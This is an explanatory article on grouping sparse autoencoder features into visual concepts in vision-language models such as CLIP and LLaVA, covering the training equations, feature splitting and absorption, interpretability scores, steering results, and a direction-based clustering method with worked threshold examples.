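# Grouping sparse autoencoder features into visual concepts in vision-language models

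## Sparse autoencoder features in models that link images and text

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the activation vectors of a larger model, the long lists of numbers that the larger model passes from layer to layer. It rewrites each vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction belongs to one unit of the autoencoder, called a feature (many papers say latent, neuron or atom). Ideally, a feature stands for something a person would recognise, such as golden retrievers or a car crash. In vision-language models, which relate images to text, this works only partly. Several features often represent one concept, such as a cat, and researchers disagree about whether to leave those features alone, group them afterwards or change the training.

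An autoencoder is needed because the model's own units are hard to interpret. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, give the example of a unit that fires for both cellphones and rulers. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction that runs across many units and letting those directions overlap slightly. If an autoencoder has many more features than the model has units, it has room to give each concept its own direction.

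### Where the autoencoder attaches

Vision-language models come in two kinds. Models like CLIP and SigLIP have an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to map an image and its caption to nearby vectors in a shared space. Models like LLaVA and Qwen-VL generate text about an image. An image encoder turns the image into vectors, a projection layer converts these into the format of word vectors, and a language model processes them together with the user's question. LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder for the first step.

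The image encoder in these models cuts the image into a grid of square patches and computes a vector for each. A 336-by-336-pixel image might give a 24-by-24 grid, or 576 patch vectors. CLIP's encoder has an extra vector that collects information about the whole image and becomes the pooled image embedding.

An autoencoder trained on pooled embeddings produces one list of active features per image. The list can show that a picture contains a cat and a sofa, but not where they are. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, training on 600,000 embeddings from COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs.

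In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained on randomly sampled patch vectors. Each feature therefore has a strength at every patch in the grid, and a heat map over the image can show where it is active. However, *CFM* (2026), which also encodes each of CLIP's patches separately, reports that noise in the patch vectors makes concepts harder to extract.

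The autoencoder can also be attached inside the language model, as in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which uses layer 21 of the 36 layers in Qwen3-VL-8B's language model. Features there are closer to the model's answer, but they are harder to interpret as visual concepts because the projection layer and the language model have already transformed the image vectors. Autoencoders trained on text may not fit those vectors. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the reconstruction error for ordinary image vectors stayed high at every depth of a LLaMA-based model but became low in the deeper layers of a Gemma-based model. *VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by attaching the autoencoder to the image encoder and using the language model's attention to identify which visual features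 are relevant to which output words.

### The equations

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ entries, and let the autoencoder have $n$ features, with $n$ usually much larger than $d$. The encoder computes the activations $z$, and the decoder computes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

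ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entry $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, or how strongly that feature fires. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $d_j$ below, is the feature's direction, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. The reconstruction is therefore a constant vector plus the sum of $z_j d_j$ over the features with non-zero activations.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two terms:

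$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The reconstruction term is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The sparsity term is the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction term. Nothing in the loss refers to concepts, so the method relies on the hope that the best way to describe an image with few features is to use the ones a person would use.

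Penalizing the sum of activations is an imperfect way to limit the number of active features, because it also shrinks activations that should be large. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) therefore used the TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, leaving reconstruction as the main training objective. On language models, this gave better reconstructions than the ReLU version at the same number of active features. A fixed $k$ doesn't account for differences in complexity between images, since a crowded street presumably needs more features than a blank wall. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced BatchTopK, which fixes only the total number of active features across a batch, so some inputs use more than $k$ features and others fewer. Both Pach and colleagues and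 Papadimitriou and colleagues chose BatchTopK for vision-language models.

Papers describe a trained autoencoder by a few standard numbers. Dictionary size is $n$, often given as the expansion factor $n/d$: Lim and colleagues expand CLIP vectors of 1,024 entries into 32,768 features, a factor of 32. The average number of non-zero activations per input goes by the name $L_0$. Explained variance, or $R^2$, measures the reconstruction against the simplest possible guess, the mean vector $\bar{x}$:

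$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean. Allowing more active features raises $R^2$ but also lengthens the list a person has to read, so a fair comparison of two autoencoders holds either $R^2$ or the number of active features fixed.

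Good scores for reconstruction and sparsity are still weak evidence that the features are concepts. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every vector perfectly with a single active feature, by storing a direction for every possible input, and would reveal nothing about the model. The stated dictionary size can also overstate how many features are in use, because some stop firing during training. In their experiments, up to 90% of features stopped firing when no countermeasures were taken. Countermeasures reduced this to 7% in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features.

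### Reading and steering a single feature

To find out what a feature responds to, researchers run a large set of images through the model and the autoencoder, then look at the images that activate the feature most. If the autoencoder runs on patch vectors, they can also highlight the patches where the feature fired. *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* describes features found this way in CLIP's image embeddings, including ones for golden retrievers, image borders and the presence of two of something.

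The sorting matters because a feature that fires on every example of a concept may still be a feature for something else. Stevens and colleagues found a feature in CLIP that fires on Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the tile pattern of the Copacabana promenade, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. They then looked for a counterpart in DINOv2, an image model trained without text, and found a feature that also fired on Brazilian pictures, but its top-activating images across ImageNet were lamps.

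Top-activating images are also a biased sample, because they leave out weaker activations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023, *Transformer Circuits Thread*) found that in a small language model, a feature's strongest activations matched its interpretation better than its weaker ones did. Pach and colleagues include weaker activations in their MonoSemanticity score, which is the average similarity of the images that activate a feature, weighted by how strongly they activate it.

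Looking at images establishes what makes a feature fire. To learn what the feature does to the model's output, researchers steer it: they change its activation and pass the altered vector on. Stevens and colleagues first encode $x$ and record the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$. They change the activation of feature $j$ from $a$ to $a'$, decode the result, and add $e$ back. Everything that the edit did not touch cancels, which leaves

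$$x' = x + (a' - a)\,d_j$$

Steering a feature thus means moving the activation vector along one fixed direction. Setting $a' = 0$, called ablation, removes the feature's contribution, and setting $a'$ above $a$ strengthens it. With such edits, Stevens and colleagues suppressed "sand" or "grass" in a model that labels the regions of a scene, and changed which bird species a classifier predicted by altering the feature for a marking.

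Pach and colleagues steer LLaVA in a similar way, by setting one feature of its image encoder to a chosen value $\alpha$ at every patch. They decode the edited activations without adding the reconstruction error back, so the language model loses whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. A poor autoencoder would therefore change LLaVA's answers even without an edit. In both versions, the formula describes only the vector at the point of the edit. Later layers are non-linear, so their response has to be measured experimentally.

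### Why one concept takes several features

Dictionary size is one cause. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides a general feature into more specific ones. For example, a small dictionary may have a single feature that fires on all cats, while a larger one trained on the same vectors may instead have separate features for Siamese cats, tabbies and kittens. Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in their language model, where the number of features for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, rose from one to three to many more as the dictionary grew from 512 features to 4,096 and then 16,384. Of the three, one responded mainly to letters, another to digits, and the last to base64 strings that encode readable text. The split features had similar directions, which several grouping methods exploit. However, they did not form a strict hierarchy, since features could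 merge as well as split as the dictionary grew.

Splitting need not be a fault. Someone studying cat breeds would want the larger dictionary, and someone who wants all cats can combine the specific features, provided that together they cover every cat. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) test for splitting by training a simple classifier on the best single feature for a concept and then on the best two. A large jump in accuracy suggests that the concept has split.

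Absorption, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one, is more troublesome because the general feature still looks correct. For example, a "cat" feature fires on tabbies, kittens and black cats but not on Siamese cats, for which a "Siamese" feature fires instead. The "cat" feature's top-activating images are all cats, so they don't show this gap.

The sparsity term causes this. Let $c$ be the model's direction for "cat" and $s$ its direction for whatever distinguishes a Siamese, both of length 1 and at right angles, and let a Siamese cat produce the vector $c + s$. An autoencoder with the features $c$ and $s$ needs two activations of 1, for a penalty of 2. If the "Siamese" feature instead has the direction $(c + s)/\sqrt{2}$, also of length 1, a single activation of $\sqrt{2}$ rebuilds the same vector exactly, for a penalty of about 1.41, so training favours the second arrangement.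 The "cat" feature must then stay off for Siamese cats, or the reconstruction would contain $c$ twice. TopK does not remove the incentive, because using one feature instead of two frees one of the $k$ places for another part of the picture.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this mechanism in a toy experiment with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they fired independently. But when one fired only with another, as "Siamese" does with "cat", the general feature stopped firing on the joint cases and the specific one absorbed its direction. They then found the same pattern in real language models. One feature fired on words that start with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word fired instead. Ablating the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, and this effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" component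 from the feature's direction. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of autoencoders they tested, and changing the dictionary size or the sparsity did not eliminate it.

The evidence comes from text, but the same arithmetic applies whenever one concept always accompanies another, which is common among visual categories. This also complicates steering. On a picture of a Siamese cat, the "cat" feature already has zero activation, so ablating it subtracts nothing, while ablating the "Siamese" feature removes the cat along with the breed. Lim and colleagues warn of a related failure in LLaVA-type models, where ablating one feature can leave the concept to reappear through a connected feature.

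In images, sparse autoencoders can also split a concept spatially. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, observe that a feature's heat map often has holes inside the object it should cover, and that different features account for neighbouring patches of the same region. They attribute this partly to a training loss that treats each patch as independent of its neighbours.

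Some concepts also occupy several features because they have several aspects. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) calls a group of features that tend to fire together, and may represent different aspects of one concept, a feature family. For a cat, these aspects might be fur, whiskers and pointed ears. Features in a family fire on the same images but may have quite different directions, whereas split features, by the paper's definition, have similar directions but hardly ever fire on the same input. A method that looks only for features that fire together could therefore group the features for whiskers and ears but miss that the features for "Siamese" and "tabby" both represent cats.

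### What "grouping" can mean

Running a sparse autoencoder on a set of images produces a table with a row for each image or patch and a column for each feature. The literature uses "grouping" or "clustering" for operations on either the rows or the columns.

Clustering image patches groups the patches of a single picture that have similar activations, which divides the picture into regions. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) divides CLIP's 14-by-14 grid into ten regions this way. It uses activations from sparse coding, which is related to the autoencoder but solves for each input's activations separately. The region that covers a cat may still contain dozens of active features.

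Clustering images by their features groups whole images that have similar sets of active features. This is useful for exploring a dataset, but a group of images of cats on sofas does not show which features belong to the cat.

Clustering features works on the columns and produces a set of features that someone can treat as one unit. *NeuronEye* (2026) has an external model write a short label for each feature and clusters features with similar labels, while Lim and colleagues cluster features whose activations rise and fall together over the words of the model's output. Only feature clustering directly addresses the problem of a cat concept split across several features, because it gives the user a definite set of activations to add up when looking for cats and to change together when steering.

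## The case for treating one feature as one concept

The simplest way to use a sparse autoencoder is to treat each feature as one concept. If a feature fires on one kind of image, and changing its activation changes the model's output accordingly, it already does what a user would want a concept to do. Grouping requires choosing a similarity measure and a cut-off, and a poor choice can put a feature for cats in the same group as a feature for the sofas they often sit on. A group also has no direction of its own, so anyone who steers with it must decide how much to change each feature. Merging features can also lose distinctions that some users want, such as the one between Siamese cats and tabbies.

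How well this argument holds depends on how many features respond to only one kind of image. Much of the evidence comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, which introduced a way to measure this.

### The MonoSemanticity score

The score measures how much the images that activate a feature resemble each other. A separate image model, DINOv2 in the main experiments, turns each image into a vector. The similarity $s_{nm}$ of images $n$ and $m$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if they have little in common. Pach and colleagues then rescale the feature's activations so that the lowest in the image set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. With $\tilde{a}_n$ for the rescaled activation on image $n$, the score is

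$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m \, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m}$$

Each pair of images counts in proportion to the product of the feature's activations on the two images, so a pair contributes only if the feature fires on both.

For example, suppose a feature fires on only three images in a large set: a tabby (1.0), a Siamese cat (0.5) and a car (0.2). The two cats have a similarity of 0.8, and each has a similarity of 0.1 with the car. The pair weights are 0.5 for the two cats, 0.2 for the tabby and the car, and 0.1 for the Siamese and the car. The score is (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.8, or about 0.54. Without the car, the score would be 0.8. If the feature fired as strongly on the car as on the tabby, the score would fall to about 0.28.

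To compare the score with human judgement, Pach and colleagues recruited 71 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each of 1,000 questions, three people saw two grids of images and chose the one whose images looked more similar and focused on the same thing. Each grid held the 16 images that most activated one feature or one of the model's own units. The majority choice agreed with the score in 82.8% of cases. Agreement was 56.6%, slightly above chance, when the two grids' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

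The overall figure is calculated as if large and small differences were equally common. Most features have low scores, so two features picked at random will usually have similar scores, and for such pairs the score poorly predicts what people would say.

### How features compare with CLIP's own units

In every layer of CLIP that Pach and colleagues tested, the best of the model's own units scored 0.01. When an autoencoder had only as many features as the layer had units, its best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of autoencoder. This improvement shows that sparsity helps even without extra features. In the last layer, about 90% of the features in the equal-width autoencoder scored higher than the units they replaced. With 64 times as many features, the best score was 1.00.

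But the best features score far above the average, which was between 0.12 and 0.23 in CLIP's last layer and never above 0.06 in layer 11. A score of 1.00 is also weaker evidence than it seems, since a feature that fires on only two near-identical photographs would get it too. The comparison with CLIP's units is probably somewhat unfair. A unit is rarely at its minimum, so after rescaling nearly every image carries some weight, and the score is close to the average similarity of the whole image set. This would explain why the units all have almost the same score.

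Higher scores also come with less accurate reconstruction of the model's vectors. When Pach and colleagues allowed only one active feature per image, the average score was 0.37, but the autoencoder explained 31% of the variance in CLIP's vectors. With 50 active features, it explained 75%, but the average score dropped to 0.07.

Single features might also match categories that people already use. Pach and colleagues tested this on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things sorted by species. They used a Matryoshka autoencoder, whose features are arranged in nested levels. The first level must give a rough reconstruction on its own, and each further level adds detail. They set the sizes of the five levels to the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the dataset. For each feature, they took the 16 images that activated it most and measured how far down the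 taxonomy a pair of them typically shared a group, from 1 for the same kingdom to 5 for the same family.

The average taxonomic depths, from the coarsest level to the finest, were 3.33, 2.92, 3.85, 3.86 and 4.06. Features at later levels are generally more specific, but they match the taxonomy only loosely. The average depth of the first three features lies between class and order, but it would be near 1 if they stood for the three kingdoms. Top-activating images can make a broad feature look narrower than it is, which may explain part of the difference.

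### Steering LLaVA through single features

A clean feature is more useful if it also controls the model's output. Pach and colleagues gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the activation of a feature for pencils, the poem first picked up attributes of pencils and then became entirely about pencils. They also gave LLaVA a photograph of a cutting board and pushed a feature for knives to negative values. LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils and then left them out, but it still described the strawberries.

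They also ran a larger test on 100 features, with the language model GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They compared feature steering with difference-in-means, a common method that steers along the difference between the average activation vectors of two sets of inputs, such as images with and without a concept. To insert a concept, they raised one feature while LLaVA answered requests such as "Invent a new holiday". To suppress a concept, they lowered the feature and checked that LLaVA still described unrelated images correctly.

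| Share of outputs that met the criterion | Single feature | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion: concept appeared | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Insertion: request still followed | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| Insertion: both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| Suppression: concept gone | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Suppression: unrelated content kept | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| Suppression: both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

Single features were no better than the older method at adding or removing the concept, but they did much less damage to the rest of the answer. This is good evidence for the single-feature view, since a clean feature should have a narrow effect. Adding the concept still failed on at least one criterion more than half the time, and removing it did so nearly half the time. Some features that detect a concept well have no clear effect when steered. Others have too broad an effect. For example, a feature for golden retrievers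 can make LLaVA mention any kind of dog. Pach and colleagues suggest that the language model may distinguish breeds less finely than the image encoder does.

### Discarding weak features and adding named ones

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) asked how many features are both readable and steerable. They trained a Matryoshka autoencoder with 65,536 features on the same layer of CLIP that Pach and colleagues had used for steering, and gave each feature two scores.

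They measured interpretability with CLIP-Dissect, which compares a feature's activations over many images with CLIP's ratings of how well each word in a list fits those images. The word whose ratings best match the activations becomes the feature's label, and the closeness of the match is the score. To measure steerability, they set the feature to a high value on a white image, prompted LLaVA to name the image's content in one word, and measured how close the answer was to the label. LLaVA answered "Dishwasher" for the feature labelled "dishwasher", but "Fax" for the feature labelled "file cabinet".

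Kulkarni and colleagues found that only 18.84% of the features were above average for both interpretability and steerability. Another 19.87% were above average only for interpretability, 25.03% only for steerability, and 36.26% for neither. The cut-offs are averages, so many features would fall below them in any dictionary, and 18.84% is not an absolute count of good features. If the two scores were independent, about 17% of the features would be above average on both, which is close to the observed share. How easy a feature is to label is therefore a weak predictor of whether it will steer LLaVA towards that label.

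They also checked how many concepts from existing word lists were the label of at least one feature. The share was 96.3% for a list of 1,197 visual concepts, but 72.8% and 55.3% for two longer lists made for ImageNet, the dataset they trained the autoencoder on. It was 28.0% for 20,000 common English words, which is less surprising because many common words don't describe anything visible.

Their remedy keeps single features but changes which ones there are:

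1. Rank the features by the sum of the two scores, keep the best 30,000 and delete the other 35,536.
2. Take a list of concepts that the user cares about and remove those that the remaining features already represent.
3. Add one new unit for each concept left on the list, and train it to match CLIP's rating of how well the concept fits each image.
4. Train the new units at the same time to restore the reconstruction quality lost in the first step, and to make the concept detectable in the rebuilt vector so that they can steer.

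Deleting the lowest-scoring features and adding new units raised interpretability by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5% on average across two LLaVA-type models and an image generator. In the original LLaVA, though, most of the gain came from the deletions, which would raise the average anyway. Kulkarni and colleagues report an average interpretability of 0.154 before the change, 0.238 for the features they kept, and 0.244 once they had added the new units. Steerability on a white image rose from 0.203 to 0.252 after the deletions and was 0.250 with the new units. The new units were the easiest to interpret, at 0.323, but steered less well than the kept features.

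### Training CLIP itself to be sparse

A sparse autoencoder extracts features from a model that was not designed to be interpretable. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, instead trained a version of CLIP whose embedding is already a sparse list of features. They changed the usual recipe in two ways, widening the final embedding 72-fold, to 55,296 entries, and applying ReLU to it. They kept CLIP's training objective, adding no reconstruction term or explicit penalty on activations. Fewer than 1% of the entries were active for a given input.

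The sparse model was about as accurate as an ordinary CLIP trained for comparison, averaging 75.6% against 75.1% on six image classification tests, although it was slightly worse on ImageNet. It was also worse at matching photographs with captions, ranking the right image first for 43.7% of captions, against 45.5% for the ordinary CLIP. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse embedding concentrates on the main subject of a picture, whereas these captions tend to mention several things. The wider embedding adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, and they leave open how much of the accuracy is due to that.

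The Sparse CLIP paper compares readability using a score called Clarity, the average similarity among all images that activate a feature, unweighted by activation. The sparser of its two models scored 0.559 on ImageNet. Two published autoencoders for CLIP scored 0.519 and 0.521, and the baseline for the dataset was 0.485. The advantage is consistent but modest, and the autoencoders differ from Sparse CLIP in other ways besides the training method.

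A bigger difference is that most Sparse CLIP features fire on both images and text, whereas Papadimitriou and colleagues found that most autoencoder features on ordinary CLIP respond to only one of the two. This makes Sparse CLIP features easy to label. Qin and colleagues feed in 98,619 words and see which ones activate a feature most. The "cat" feature fires on photographs of cats, cat logos and pictures of the written word. This is close to one feature representing one concept, but it is one of a few chosen examples, and another feature mixes dog roses with rose hips. Sparse CLIP also has to be trained from scratch, so it cannot explain a CLIP model that is already in use.

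### Reading a network's own neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues for a more radical position, that a network's neurons are mostly legible without an autoencoder. He calls this a working hypothesis. He thinks researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, and that the concepts that seemed arbitrarily mixed in one neuron are usually related. The standard example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped contour, because it also fires on fox faces and V-shaped flames.

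Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job and about 7% have two related ones. He says this audit is preliminary and the numbers depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one thing.

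People often compare the 90% with 1.7%, the share of neurons that Cammarata's 2023 project could interpret, but thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures are not directly comparable. The 1.7% was for GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and came from older tools. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a new estimate of about 70% for GPT-2 XL, from a random sample of 500 neurons. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and IBTimes UK reports that several of its examples still look mixed to him.

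The essay may not contradict the score of 0.01 for CLIP's units, because the two are partly about different things. Pach and colleagues mostly scored entries of the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output, while the neurons in GPT-2 XL are units inside the layers. Those neurons could be readable even if residual stream entries are not. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects researchers to need different tools for the two kinds of unit, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

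Even if Cammarata is right, representing a concept may still require several neurons. He reports that a small network has one neuron for many kinds of car, and that in a larger network this neuron splits into many specific ones. This resembles feature splitting in autoencoders, and anyone who wanted to capture all cars would again have to group these neurons.

### Purity and coverage

Researchers who group features can accept most of these results and still object that they concern only half of the question. Let $F$ be the set of images on which a feature fires and $C$ the set of images that show a concept. Two different ratios matter:

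$$\text{purity} = \frac{|F \cap C|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|F \cap C|}{|C|}$$

Purity is the share of a feature's images that show the concept, and coverage is the share of the concept's images that the feature fires on. In a set with 100 pictures of cats, a feature that fires on 30 tabbies and nothing else has a purity of 1 as a cat detector, but a coverage of only 0.3. Grouping it with a feature for 25 Siamese cats and another for 25 black cats raises coverage to 0.8 and keeps purity at 1.

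The cats that a feature misses do not affect its MonoSemanticity score. If the feature does not fire on an image, every pair containing that image has a weight of zero and drops out of both sums. In the three-image example, adding a thousand such cats would leave the score at 0.54. Narrow features tend to score higher, because photographs of tabbies resemble each other more than photographs of cats in general. On iNaturalist, the average score rose from 0.06 at the coarsest level to 0.24 at the finest. The higher top scores of wider dictionaries may therefore partly reflect concepts being split more finely.

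The user study has the same limit, because participants saw only images on which the feature fired. A check for duplicates has it too. Pach and colleagues compared the 16 top-activating images of every pair among some 12,000 features, and only about 16,000 of 75 million pairs shared any image. This shows that the features are rarely copies of each other, but a feature for tabbies and one for Siamese cats would share no images either.

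Other results suggest that coverage is a problem. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that feature splitting may be connected to the concepts missing from their dictionary. If "algebra" and "geometry" each have a feature, "math" may not be the best label for any feature. In Sparse CLIP, Qin and colleagues removed an image's correct label from the model's answers by switching off the features that the label's name activated most. The more features they switched off, the further the answers moved from the label, so no single feature carried the whole concept. A concept can also divide into parts. The Cognitive Revolution describes work on vision models in which a rabbit takes up a few dimensions rather than one, with the ears in one place and the face in another.

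How much this matters depends on what the feature is used for. A pure "tabby" feature is enough to explain why a model called a picture a cat. But concluding that the model has not detected a cat, or removing cats from its answers, requires features that cover every kind of cat. Hindustan Times reports a similar worry from Nanda about neurons, that understanding some of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture.

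Defenders of single features can answer that grouping may raise coverage but lower purity. Suppose someone adds a "fur" feature to the three cat features above, and it catches 10 more cats but also fires on 40 dogs. Coverage rises from 0.8 to 0.9, while purity falls from 1 to about 0.69. They can also point to the units that Kulkarni and colleagues added, which learn from CLIP's rating of the whole concept, so training encourages them to fire on every kind of cat. However, this approach works only for concepts that someone has put on the list.

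## Grouping the features active in one image

Many uses of an autoencoder concern a single image. Someone who wants to remove the cat from a picture, or to find out why a model called the cat a dog, needs only the features that fire on that picture. There are usually dozens or hundreds of these to group, compared with tens of thousands in the full dictionary.

Working from one image also avoids part of the absorption problem. In a photograph of a Siamese cat, the "Siamese" feature fires in place of the "cat" feature, so it is among the active features to be grouped. But the resulting group describes only that photograph. A photograph of a tabby activates other features, and matching the two groups requires a separate step.

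### Clustering by direction

Daujotas (2024), in the LessWrong post *Case Study*, grouped features to edit generated pictures. Some image generators, including Kandinsky 2.2, take a CLIP embedding as a description of what to draw, so a user can change the picture by editing the embedding instead of writing a prompt. Editing one feature at a time is tedious because several active features often seem to represent the same thing.

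The autoencoder in the case study has 81,920 features, 64 for each of the 1,280 entries in CLIP's pooled image embedding. Daujotas trained it on 5 million images from LAION-2B, the dataset used to train that version of CLIP. About 26% of the features never fire, which leaves 60,620 in use. An average image activates about 60 of them, and the reconstruction explains 65% of the variance. Without a good measure of interpretability, Daujotas chose between training runs by looking at samples of their features.

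Daujotas argues for grouping features instead of using a sparser autoencoder to shorten the list, because the extra features capture nuances of a subject. A sparser autoencoder tends to have more generic features and reconstructs the embedding less accurately. Grouping keeps the nuances and still gives the user a manageable number of controls.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Encode the image and keep every feature $j$ with a non-zero activation $a_j$.
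2. Scale each feature's direction to length 1, giving $u_j = d_j / \lVert d_j \rVert$.
3. Sort these directions into $k$ groups with spherical k-means, weighting each feature by its activation. Repeat this for a range of values of $k$.
4. Add up the activations in each group, and keep the largest $k$ for which every group's sum reaches a threshold $\tau$.

Spherical k-means sorts directions by angle. It starts with $k$ centres and assigns each feature to the centre at the smallest angle. It then moves each centre to the weighted average direction of its members, and repeats these two steps until no feature changes group. If $C_i$ is the set of features in group $i$, the new centre and the final choice of $k$ are

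$$\mu_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in C_i} a_j u_j}{\big\lVert \sum_{j \in C_i} a_j u_j \big\rVert}, \qquad k^{*} = \max\Big\{k : \min_i \sum_{j \in C_i} a_j \ge \tau\Big\}$$

The sum in the second formula is the group's activation mass. Daujotas uses it as a rough measure of importance, because lowering the activations of fog features thins the fog in the generated picture, and lowering those of animal features shrinks the animal until it disappears. The threshold rules out groups too weak to have a visible effect. It is a fixed sum, not a percentage of the image's total, so an image with more total activation can have more groups. The most useful values for this autoencoder were 20 and 5, and another autoencoder would need its own values.

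Features that fire on the same image are candidates for the same group, but they are grouped together only if their directions are similar enough. Features for whiskers and pointed ears may therefore be in different groups even though both belong to the cat.

### What the threshold does

The grouping depends heavily on $\tau$. Suppose six features fire on a picture of a cat on a sofa, and their directions lie in a plane, so a single angle describes each direction.

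| Feature | Angle | Activation | Group at τ = 20 | Group at τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0° | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Fur | 10° | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Kitten | 20° | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Sofa | 90° | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| Cushion | 100° | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Film grain | 200° | 6 | 2 | 5 |

The activations add up to 55, so at $\tau = 20$ there can be at most two groups. The best split into two puts the three cat features in one group, with a mass of 27, and everything else in the other, with a mass of 28. Every feature must belong to a group, and film grain is grouped with the sofa because its angle to the average direction of the two sofa features is about 107°, compared with about 166° for the cat features. A user who turned down the second group to remove the sofa would also change the grain of the picture.

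At $\tau = 5$, six groups are not allowed because "kitten" alone has a mass of only 4, but five groups are. Merging "fur" and "kitten", the weakest pair of close neighbours, distorts the directions least and gives groups with masses of 14, 13, 15, 7 and 6. Film grain now has its own group, but the cat and the sofa are each split across two groups, which is the problem grouping was supposed to solve.

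No value of $\tau$ produces the three groups most people would draw here, which have masses of 27, 22 and 6. A threshold of 6 or less allows three groups but also five, and the algorithm keeps the larger number. A threshold above 6 rules out three groups because the film grain has a mass of only 6. The rule checks only the mass of each group, not how well separated the groups are. One weak but distinct feature is enough to make the grouping wrong, and a real picture with 60 active features may well have several.

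Real directions have 1,280 entries instead of two. In so many dimensions, unrelated directions tend to be nearly at right angles, so small differences in angle can determine which group a leftover feature joins. K-means can also produce different groups depending on where its centres start.

### Icons and image editing

Daujotas shows users what a group represents with a generated image called an icon. To make one, Daujotas starts with the features of a neutral base image and reduces their activations to a fifth so that they are easy to override. Daujotas then sets the group's features to a fixed high value, decodes the result into a CLIP embedding and passes it to Kandinsky 2.2. Values between 20 and 150 worked well with this generator. Daujotas found these settings by trial and error, and they differ for other generators.

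Icons show a group without the things that happen to surround it in photographs, and they let readers compare many groups at a glance. They can also convey concepts that are hard to put into words. However, part of each icon comes from the generator, Kandinsky, which has to turn any embedding into a complete picture. The values used to make icons are also probably well above those in ordinary images, given that 20 is a useful threshold for the mass of a whole group, so an icon may exaggerate the concept.

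One reader of the post noticed that the demonstration labeled a leopard as a tiger. The generated animals were spotted or black, never striped. Daujotas accepted the correction. The group of features seems to have encoded the coat correctly, and the mistake was in the name a person gave it.

Editing a picture means changing all the activations in a group together. If the user multiplies them by a factor $g$ and adds back the reconstruction error, as in the steering formula for a single feature, the new vector is

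$$x' = x + (g - 1)\sum_{j \in C} a_j d_j$$

Setting $g = 0$ removes the group's contribution, and setting $g = 2$ doubles it. This partly answers the objection that a group has no direction of its own, because the image determines the proportions in which to change the features. However, the resulting direction applies only to that image.

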